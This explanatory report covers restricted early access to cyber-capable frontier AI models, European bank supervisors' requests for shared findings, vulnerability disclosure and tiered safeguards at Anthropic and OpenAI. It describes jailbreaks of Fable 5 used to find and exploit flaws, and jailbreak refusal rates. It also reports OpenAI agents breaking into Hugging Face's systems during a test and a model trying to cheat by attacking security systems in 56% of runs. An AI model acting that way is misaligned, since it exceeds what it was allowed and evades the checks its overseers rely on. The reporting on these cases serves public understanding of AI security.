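# Restricted early access to frontier AI models, and what regulators ask firms to share

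## Restricted access, software flaws and jailbreaks: the basic terms

Restricted early access means giving a new AI model to selected institutions before, or instead of, offering it to everyone. In late May 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) planned to urge US banks already using Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to share information with European rivals that could not get the model, according to The Irish Times' *ECB summons banks to urge them to fix flaws* (2026). The ECB could ask this of US banks because it oversees about 111 of the largest banks in the euro area, including subsidiaries of JPMorgan Chase and other Wall Street firms.

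Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but the ECB was interested in its ability to find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. A bank with the model can search its own systems before criminals get a similar model. By mid-May, large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, according to a Reuters report cited in CNA's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks*. What those banks could usefully have told a European rival is less obvious than the ECB's request suggests, because some of what a bank learns from such a model would help any bank, but some is useful to only one company.

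In a *restricted access programme*, a developer lets only selected or verified users work with a model, or with some of its capabilities. One example is Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave the first outside users access to Mythos Preview. The organisations admitted to such a programme are called *partners*. These programmes concern *frontier AI models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In a *staged release*, the developer gives successively wider groups access to a model and decides again before each step. In a *general release*, the model is available to any customer, with safeguards in place. A restricted programme can be the first step of a staged release, but the developer need not promise any further steps. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, ruled out general release of Mythos Preview for the time being but expressed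 the hope that users would one day work safely with models of the same class.

The ECB is a *supervisor*, a public authority that oversees individual firms. Supervisors often work through *supervisory expectations*, statements of what they want firms to do under existing rules. A European bank is a *peer* of a US bank in Frankfurt, meaning another firm in the same sector and often a competitor. Microsoft or Anthropic is a *supplier*, a company whose software, cloud service or AI model the bank depends on. The ECB made its appeal in the hope of *collective defence*, the protection firms gain by pooling knowledge of threats, flaws and fixes.

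### The path of a software vulnerability

A *software vulnerability* is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use, and an *exploit* is the working code or method for using it. A flaw can exist for decades before anyone writes an exploit for it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for tight security. An attacker could have used the flaw to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

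Until that discovery the flaw was a *zero-day*, which Anthropic defines as a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. Developers cannot fix a flaw they do not know about, so whoever finds it first has the advantage. A security specialist at a British bank, quoted anonymously in Computer Weekly's *UK financial regulators rush to assess risks of Anthropic AI model*, said that people had always been able to find flaws, but that someone with this model could find and exploit them before the software's owners had time to react.

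Anthropic reported the OpenBSD flaw privately to the system's maintainers and described it publicly once they had fixed it. This is an example of *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells whoever can fix the flaw and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. The *embargo* is the period in which those who know of the flaw agree not to publish it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* caps the embargo at 90 days for flaws reported before 2027 and at shorter periods for flaws reported later. For flaws that still lacked a fix in April, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can reconstruct the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can check that they match it.

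Few of the flaws found by AI models have been fixed, as the one in OpenBSD was. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which shows that by 2 November 2026 its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read. Outside security firms had examined 6,376 of these and judged 6,009, about 94%, to be real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, of which 3,225 had not been checked by an outside firm and may include false alarms. They had released fixes for 629, roughly one in eight. Anthropic says that human review limits the pace, and that it has confirmed flaws it has not yet had the capacity to report. The gap between reports and fixes suggests that maintainers are at least as short of time as the reviewers. Until a flaw is fixed, an attacker with a comparable model may find it independently.

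A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the patch and work back from the changes. That used to take specialists weeks. Security researchers call a flaw an *N-day* when it is public but only some machines have the patch. The time before a given machine receives the patch is the *patch gap*. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft issued the relevant patch.

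Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, measured how much of that delay is left. They gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the programs embedded in web pages. The model could see the public code change but had no internet access. For 14 of the fixes, it produced an input that crashed the old version but not the new one, the first after about 12 minutes. It then built working exploits for eight of the flaws, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had taken a median of 19 days to move these fixes from its public code into a release, so even users who updated on release day would typically have been exposed for more than two weeks.

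Windows was harder because Microsoft keeps the source code secret. The model still built eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000, that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which Xiao and colleagues use as an example of fairly fast patching, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

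The developer ran these tests on its own model, and they leave out much of a real attack. The Firefox trials used only the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser, and a criminal must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, the results roughly support the statement by Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, in the interview carried by The Irish Times that someone might work back from a patch to the flaw in perhaps 30 minutes. The first crash took 12 minutes on Firefox and 31 on Windows, and a usable exploit took longer.

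A patch fixes a flaw on a machine only once it is installed. Anthropic's count of 629 fixes covers patches released, which may or may not have reached the machines that need them. Industrial controls and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows and get their patches late. During the embargo, a bank that merely runs the software has no patch to install, though it can watch for attacks or take a system offline. Each additional person who knows of the flaw also adds to the risk of a leak. After the patch comes out, the bank is largely responsible for any delay, and Elderson demanded that banks install patches much faster than is now usual in the market.

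### Four things that resemble restricted access

Government evaluators may also work with models that the public cannot use, sometimes before any release. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute reported an improvement over earlier models on tests that have grown over the years from simple chat questions to multi-step simulated attacks. Evaluators want to know how dangerous a model is, and their work does not repair anyone's systems, whereas partners want to find the flaws in their own software.

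Safeguards on a public model restrict what the model will do, while a restricted access programme restricts who may use it. Developers combine the two. In October 2026 Anthropic launched an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualifying security professionals its most capable models with fewer of the filters that block cyber requests. It is moving Glasswing's members into one of the programme's three tiers. A programme like this can restrict access to a particular capability of a model that is already available to ordinary customers.

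A model's *weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, and the developer cannot monitor them or take the copy back. A restricted access programme therefore depends on the weights staying with the developer or with cloud companies it trusts. They do not always stay there. In 2022, Stability AI at first let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only over the internet, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

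Export controls are laws that ban the sale of goods and technology to particular countries or buyers, or require a license for it. Anthropic gave Mythos's abilities as its reason for limiting access and did not cite a legal bar on foreign customers. A developer can revise such a choice without a change in the law, though the two kinds of restriction may feel much alike to a bank in Milan that cannot get the model.

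### Three kinds of knowledge a partner may hold

When people talk about the knowledge Mythos produces, they usually mean the flaws it finds in software. If a bank finds a flaw in a program it wrote itself, it can fix the flaw, and the details are of little use to a rival that does not run the program. If the flaw is in a supplier's product, the supplier has to write the patch. Until it does, a peer that is told about the flaw mostly cannot repair it, and an attacker could use the details. It is therefore useful to tell the software's maker about a new flaw first, and to tell peers once they can install a patch or put some other protection in place.

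A *jailbreak* is an input or method that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Neither the OpenBSD maintainers nor a bank can fix a jailbreak of Mythos. The model's developer has to retrain the model or change the filters around it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, the fix reaches all users at once, without the patch gap that banks face with software flaws. However, the developer cannot update copies of published weights.

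The word "vulnerability" covers both sorts of flaw, so a reader of Anthropic's pages could easily mix them up. Its coordinated disclosure policy deals with flaws in other people's software, while *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, an older Anthropic page, is about risks in AI models. The older page argues that developers need a way to tell each other about these risks and their remedies, as software firms already do for software. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* leaves adversarial testing of its models outside the scope of ordinary security reports. It directs people who find jailbreaks to a separate address and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem.

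Any peer can use practical lessons about scanning and patching. A partner learns how to set the model to work on a large body of code, how many of its findings turn out to be false, and how many reports a supplier can absorb in a month. These lessons need not identify an unpatched flaw. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, Microsoft had rated 14 of 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. A bank that delays low-rated patches can change its practice because of that result without seeing any exploit code. The result also fits what Elderson (2026) told financiers in June in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*: models like Mythos can combine seemingly minor flaws into a serious attack.

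The ECB's appeal in May seems to have been mainly for this kind of practical knowledge. Elderson spoke of banks sharing experiences, and of US banks passing on lessons from testing the model. But such lessons can also reveal a bank's weaknesses. If a bank says it found most of its problems in the software that handles payments, other banks learn where to look, but so do attackers, who could exploit any flaws that have not yet been patched.

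### From GPT-2 to Mythos

Developers held back models well before any of them could write exploits. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text, but withheld the full version over fears of malicious use and published one 8% of the size (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). In May it recast the decision as a "staged release", MIT Technology Review reported. Over nine months it released four versions of increasing size while selected research institutions studied the full model. Solaiman et al. (2019) explained in OpenAI's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that staging was meant to allow time between releases to weigh risks and benefits. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose the early users, partly because outside auditors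 might fear losing their access if they published unflattering results.

The staged release of GPT-2 ended with its weights made public. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described a more lasting arrangement, which he called "structured access". The developer keeps the model on its own servers, lets people use it remotely, and controls both what they can do with it and whether they can modify it. Restricted programmes for cyber-capable models use the same technical arrangement. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, give Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks as a main reason why Anthropic chose Glasswing over a general release. That ability also makes early access valuable to defenders. An institution that had to wait for GPT-2 missed a chance to study it, whereas a bank that has to wait for Mythos goes on running software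 whose flaws others can already look for, and depends on them to report what they find.

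## How a restricted access programme works

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began restricting their cyber-capable models in nearly opposite ways. Anthropic picked about 50 organisations and gave them a model that nobody else could use. OpenAI asked people who defend computer systems to prove their identity, and relaxed the safeguards on its models for those who did. The two designs have since become more alike. Security teams now apply to either company for one of several tiers of access, while ordinary customers get very capable models with most of the hacking ability blocked.

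### Deciding that a model is too dangerous for general release

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws to its general skill with code. A model that can understand and modify complex software can also find what is wrong with it, so Anthropic could not simply leave that ability out. In May, Anthropic said it had not released such a model to the public because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. By that reasoning, the restriction could end once safeguards are strong enough, even if the model remains just as capable.

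OpenAI judges dangerous capabilities by its own written rules, the Preparedness Framework, which set a Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and write working exploits for them, with no human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a goal.

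In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was at the Critical level. It confirmed this on 1 September, and *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found and used two zero-days during it. In a separate trial led by experts, Astra found a way to run commands on a computer once a well-protected browser had opened a file.

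OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It had written the threshold and judged the results itself, as Anthropic had made its own judgement about Mythos Preview. A published threshold at least lets outsiders compare the decision with the stated rule.

### Choosing partners

When Project Glasswing launched on 7 April, it took partners by invitation. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), one of the cloud companies that host Mythos Preview, could not sign up. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), AWS staff would contact the organisations on an initial list. The 11 launch partners were AWS, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase (the only bank), the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations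 that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic set the price for partners at $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens the model writes. It also committed up to $100 million in credits to cover the cost.

On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in more than 15 countries. They included organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many were suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners. This way of choosing partners favours organisations that write widely used software, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. A medium-sized bank that mostly runs other companies' programs ranks low by the same measure, even if it wants to scan its systems.

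OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February and expanded it on 14 April, saying it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) promised clear criteria and increasingly automated checks, and set out plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's much narrower rollout.

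The contrast was weaker at the top of OpenAI's programme, where anyone who wanted its best security tools still had to fill in a further application form, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out at the time. The current rules also give OpenAI discretion. It considers the applicant's intended use and ability to strengthen security more widely, and a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

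### Checking identities and accounts

According to Willison, individuals applying to OpenAI in the spring sent a photograph of a government identity document, which the company Persona processed. That check establishes who opened an account but does not prevent someone else from taking it over later. OpenAI therefore requires individual users to have a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves they are the account holder. It also disables password sign-in on their accounts, so a stolen password cannot be used to sign in.

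In May, organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in system resisted phishing, the use of fake messages or websites to steal login details, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI therefore relied on each organisation's word about how well it protected its employees' accounts. The partners Anthropic added in June had to meet security requirements to join, but its announcement did not list those requirements.

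### What users may do with the model

Glasswing's purpose is defensive. According to Fortune (2026), launch partners use Mythos Preview for defensive security work and share what they learn with the wider industry, while the other early partners may scan their own systems and open-source code. The defensive-use condition applies to the programme, and Anthropic can agree on different uses with other customers. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* cites a June report in the Financial Times that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations.

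OpenAI limits its users to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. Security companies, however, can join a separate partner programme and use the models on their clients' behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among its members. The client receives the findings but not access to the model. A bank that cannot get a restricted model, or has nobody trained to use it, could hire one of these security companies.

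Contract terms are not enough on their own, because a request to test a server may look the same whether or not the user has permission to test it. Developers therefore also control what the model will do for each user.

### Relaxing the safeguards

OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain requests and runs separate programs, called classifiers, that screen for misuse. A restricted access programme can relax either of these protections.

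In April OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for users in the highest tiers. It refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and can look for flaws in a program without its source code. In May OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to organisations that protect critical infrastructure. The company had trained this first version mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test.

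OpenAI illustrated the difference with a publicly known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit. For a verified user, the same model wrote one and built a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. When the user wanted to run the exploit against a live website, the model offered only defensive help. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live site and tested it on the practice server.

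By August OpenAI was calling its programme Daybreak and had split it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models without the outer cyber filters. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI compared the tiers using a set of requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests in its ordinary form and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

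Removing the outer filters made almost no difference to these requests, because the model was still trained to refuse them. The test covers only the most sensitive work, so it does not measure how useful Blue is for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or checking patches. But a defender who needs to prove that a complicated attack would work has good reason to want Red.

The special models have also become more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits on one test, but did worse on another that included writing up its findings. OpenAI attributed the worse result partly to shorter reports. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI claims that the new model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. In May OpenAI's selected users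 had mainly received a more willing model, but by November, if the company's tests are right, the model they received was also more skilled.

### Where the model runs and who watches it

Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms, so they have to send their code to another company's servers. An official told The Indian Express that India's national cyber agency, CERT-In, has access to Mythos but tests it only on small sets of data because it is wary of exposing sensitive government information to a system it does not control.

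In December, Anthropic also made a newer version, Mythos 5.2, available to US public bodies through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for US government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Security teams must pass Anthropic's checks and meet further requirements. Approved customers can use Mythos there even on work that falls under US arms export rules.

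Customer privacy can make it harder for the developer to detect misuse. Some customers have "zero data retention", under which the developer does not keep their requests. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit access to its permissive models under such arrangements and through other companies' platforms, where it may know less about who the user is and what they are doing. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires customers with zero data retention to set up an additional safety process, and it accepts requests only from approved internet addresses.

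OpenAI also has to monitor the models themselves. In July its AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber test. OpenAI later built a simulation that gave models hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of runs and Astra in none, according to OpenAI. The company still monitors Astra's reasoning and actions in ordinary use and stops tasks that seem to go beyond what the user authorised. This can interrupt legitimate work, especially when an agent runs for a long time.

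### Letting more people in

An invitation-only programme cannot grow indefinitely. In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It also expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without effective safeguards. Those outside the programme would then face attackers with similar tools, without the head start that partners had.

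Anthropic also began its Cyber Verification Program in the spring, at first only for its ordinary models. The expanded version of 6 October, which is absorbing Glasswing, offers Mythos 5.1 in every tier, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The broadest tier, Defense Access, is meant for defensive work, according to NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the announcement. Regional hospitals, municipal utilities, universities, small security firms and individual researchers with a record of finding flaws can qualify for this tier, and Anthropic aims to answer applications within days, according to the same article.

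Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, in which security specialists simulate an attack to find weaknesses. Anthropic still blocks these users from actions that could cause physical damage or mass disruption, such as deploying ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

The new arrangement extends well beyond the technology giants in the original group. Interact Software, which makes workplace intranets, received Mythos 5.1 through Defense Access in October, according to the company's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026). It would have needed an invitation under the April design.

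OpenAI's access has not widened as steadily, because each new model can start with tighter limits than the one before. On 1 September OpenAI planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced security work, followed by Daybreak Blue users. In late November it still gave Blue users the same version of Astra as ordinary customers and reserved the less restricted version for Red. The same limits applied to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. A Blue user who wanted fewer refusals had to choose an older model, such as GPT-6 Sol.

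### One model with different safeguards

A company can now release a model to the public while limiting some of its abilities to certain customers. Anthropic offers one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block most cyber work, while verified users can get Claude Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic had already split Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in this way before a US government directive suspended access to both in June. The split lets the public use the model's other abilities, such as writing ordinary software, without waiting for Anthropic to decide that the model's hacking skills are safe to release.

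OpenAI does much the same with Astra but uses a single name. Ordinary customers get the standard safeguards, approved Red users get fewer refusals, and accounts that OpenAI considers risky get more.

| Users | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | Fable 5.1, with most cyber work blocked | Astra and other general models, with standard safeguards |
| Approved defenders | Defense Access, including Mythos 5.1 | Daybreak Blue, with fewer refusals on some models but not Astra |
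| Approved teams that simulate attacks | Red Team Access, including Mythos 5.1 | Daybreak Red, including GPT-5.6-Cyber and fewer refusals on Astra |
| Users with further approval | Mythos 5.2 on AWS GovCloud, for US public-sector security teams | GPT-6 Cyber, for selected Red organisations |

*Access to the main models in late November and early December 2026.*

Splitting a model this way carries a risk that Glasswing did not have at first, because anyone can open an account and try to get around the safeguards on Fable or Astra. When only partners could reach Mythos Preview, a stranger first needed a partner's access. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would be a serious gap if training were the only protection, because an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers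 and watches for patterns across several conversations.

The safeguards also block honest users. Anthropic says it is still trying to reduce how often they block people who are just writing secure code, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more trouble at launch than it ultimately wanted.

### Three approaches to differential access

*Differential access* means managing who can use an AI model's cyber abilities to give defenders an advantage over attackers. Policy researchers distinguish three approaches, which they see as points on a scale.

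The most open approach is to *promote access*. It suits abilities that pose little risk, or that attackers can already get elsewhere. The developer makes them widely available and may encourage defenders to use them, for example by covering the cost. Small companies and independent researchers get access, but the developer has little control over misuse.

A developer *manages access* by choosing which of a model's abilities each user gets, based on the risk and how far it trusts the user. This suits more dangerous abilities that many defenders need. The developer has to check users, monitor them and control what each one can do, which takes time and can delay legitimate work.

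Under the strictest approach, *deny by default*, the developer admits only a few defenders and monitors them closely. It is meant for model abilities that could, for example, let a small criminal group attack as capably as a well-funded state. In the extreme case, only people at the developer or in a government use the model directly, and they test other organisations' defences for them.

A developer that uses this scheme first rates the model's skills in several areas of cybersecurity and takes the highest score. It then considers how well each defender could use and protect the model, and how much harm an attack on that defender would do. These considerations can conflict. For example, a water company may be vital to a city but have few security staff, so it badly needs help and is also a risky place to put a powerful hacking tool.

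In April, Glasswing came close to denying access by default. Most of its launch partners were technology companies that could use the model well and made products millions of people relied on. The June expansion brought in more water and healthcare organisations, where the conflict is sharper. Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue manage access, as did OpenAI's original identity-based programme. GPT-6 Cyber is stricter, because even organisations already in Daybreak Red need separate approval for it.

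Both companies also promote access to less dangerous tools. OpenAI's Codex for Open Source offers free security scanning and had reached more than 1,000 projects by April. Anthropic sells business customers Claude Security, which uses the company's public models to scan code and suggest patches.

Strict control can backfire if attackers get similar abilities elsewhere while defenders are still waiting. Some researchers already say Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from models with public weights, according to The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI's test results support them on advanced exploit work. But the results do not measure how good the public models are, which also affects whether attackers have the advantage.

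### Vendors as a weak point

Glasswing's restrictions failed in its first month. In April 2026, news reports revealed that unauthorised people had used Mythos Preview through an outside vendor.

The incident shows that a model can be within reach of many more people than a short list of partners suggests. A developer can vet a partner carefully and still know almost nothing about the partner's contractors. The developer's own contractors can also be a weak point. Each extra company has staff and accounts to protect, and access to a rare model makes those accounts more attractive to thieves. This risk is likely to grow as programmes admit thousands of users, including organisations with less money for security than Apple or JPMorganChase.

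Hardware keys and approved internet addresses make stolen login details less useful. They protect less against an employee of an approved company who misuses legitimate access, so the developer also needs to notice unusual activity. If the model's weights remain on its servers, the developer can then close the account, but it cannot take back information about a flaw the user has already found.

OpenAI's partner programme involves a similar trade-off. Clients do not receive their own access to the model, so there are fewer accounts to steal. But an intruder in one of the security companies that serve them could gain both access to a powerful model and detailed knowledge of many clients' systems.

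## Who gets access, and who decides

Admitting more partners gets more flaws repaired but also creates more accounts for thieves to steal, so a developer has to choose whom to admit. Anthropic and OpenAI made that choice themselves in spring 2026, but in June the US government took over part of it.

### Grounds for choosing a partner

Anthropic's main stated test for access is how many people an attack on the partner's code would harm. Broadridge, whose software serves a large part of the financial industry, does well on that test. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that the company joined Project Glasswing in June.

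A partner also has to be able to fix the flaws the model finds, and the developer has to trust the partner to keep the model from people who would misuse it. Nationality matters to governments, which may not want foreigners to use a tool that can break into computers. The influence of commercial ties is harder to judge from outside. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners of Glasswing, and all three offer Mythos Preview through their clouds. But they also maintain some of the most widely used software in the world, so Anthropic had good reason to pick them regardless of those ties.

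These grounds can conflict. Suppose two volunteers maintain a small open-source program that thousands of companies have built into their products. An attack on it could do enormous damage, so the volunteers should be among the first to get the model. But they would then have hundreds of possible flaws to check in their spare time, and might fix only a few. A developer can ease the conflict by offering help along with the model. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

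### Mostly American at first

All 11 launch partners of Project Glasswing are based in the United States. The largest American banks also had a meeting about Mythos with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve.

American institutions were not guaranteed access, however. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about getting the model. Even CISA, the US government's cyberdefence agency, did not get access until about 10 June. Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had still not set clear parameters for how the agency should use the model.

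At the International Monetary Fund and World Bank meetings in Washington in April, some finance officials were concerned that financial systems outside the US were at a disadvantage because they had little access to Mythos, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators from major economies, was collecting information about the model's risks from its members. Tiff Macklem, the Bank of Canada governor who heads the FSB's risk-monitoring committee, promised that the board would share the information it had.

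A supervisor can use such information to anticipate the sort of attack to expect, but a bank cannot use it to search its own systems for flaws. At the end of May, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks had not yet arranged access to Mythos.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave access to some organisations from a few other jurisdictions before any from the European Union, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The Board is the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. On the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the European Commission that it would let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The expansion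 of 2 June included organisations in some EU member states, but not all.

### The European Systemic Risk Board's warning

On 25 June the Board adopted a *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). The Board noted that financial firms use many of the same cloud providers, programs and open-source components, so a single flaw can expose many of them at once. Trouble at one bank can then spread to others through payment settlement systems. The Board described three asymmetries that models like Mythos create or worsen.

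Access can differ between jurisdictions. Most leading developers are in the United States, with some in China. Mistral, in France, is the only prominent one in the EU. European banks therefore depend on companies that answer to foreign governments. The Board feared that a foreign government could use access as leverage, or even to put direct pressure on the EU's financial system. It thought lasting export controls on such models were plausible, since governments once controlled exports of encryption and now restrict those of advanced chips.

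Another gap is between attackers and defenders. A capable model lets a criminal on a low budget do work that used to take experts, such as combining minor flaws into a serious attack or adapting an exploit to a particular bank. Defenders can use the same tools but cannot act on the results as quickly, because they have to keep services running, test each patch, wait for suppliers and look after old systems whose designers gave little thought to security. The Board expected attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term, and defenders in the longer term.

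The last divide is between well-resourced and poorly resourced firms. Some costs, such as licences for defensive tools and dealings with regulators, are not much lower for small firms, so they take up a larger share of a small bank's budget. Specialists are also hard to find. Because financial firms are closely connected, the weakest can endanger the others.

To reduce the gap between jurisdictions, the Board called for the EU and its member states to have "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. It did not define the phrase or ask for every bank to get every model. It wanted the measures to be timely and coherent, and to account for the different parts of the financial industry.

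The Board also argued that if only certain kinds of institution or certain countries in the EU got access, the single market in finance would fragment and lose liquidity and depth. The warning does not explain how, but the Board says in its longer report that investors may charge more to lend in the EU and move business elsewhere if they think it is badly defended. The same could happen within the EU if one member state's banks have a powerful model and a neighbour's banks do not.

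Wider access would do much less to reduce the other two asymmetries. A small bank that received Mythos would still have few engineers and would still have to test patches before installing them. The Board seems to have recognised this, because it suggested that existing industry schemes for tackling common problems together might be extended to the use of these models.

### The case for a small first group

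The Board's own account of patching is one of the best arguments for starting small. Critical flaws used to be rare enough for a bank to assess each one and test the patch. If many arrive at once, the bank has to either stay exposed for longer or test less and risk an outage. The Board cites estimates that an outage caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion.

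By 2 June the first 50 or so Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. If hundreds of banks had joined them in April, many would have scanned the same operating systems and sent duplicate reports to the same overstretched suppliers. A supplier that has the model can fix a flaw once for all its customers, including banks that have never used Mythos. Keeping the group small also limits the number of people who could leak the model or details of unpatched flaws.

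This is a strong argument for beginning with companies that make widely used software, but it does not explain why the first group should include JPMorganChase and no European bank. Banks also run software they wrote themselves, which Microsoft's patches won't fix. The argument also weakens with time. If other companies catch up as quickly as Anthropic expected, attackers may have a similar model before a bank that waits a year gets access.

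### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. Both models were offline three days later. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (Freifeld, 2026).

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, found that certain prompts could jailbreak Fable 5, getting it to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability. The government acted after learning of the researchers' report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

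At 5:21 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model unless the government granted a licence. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

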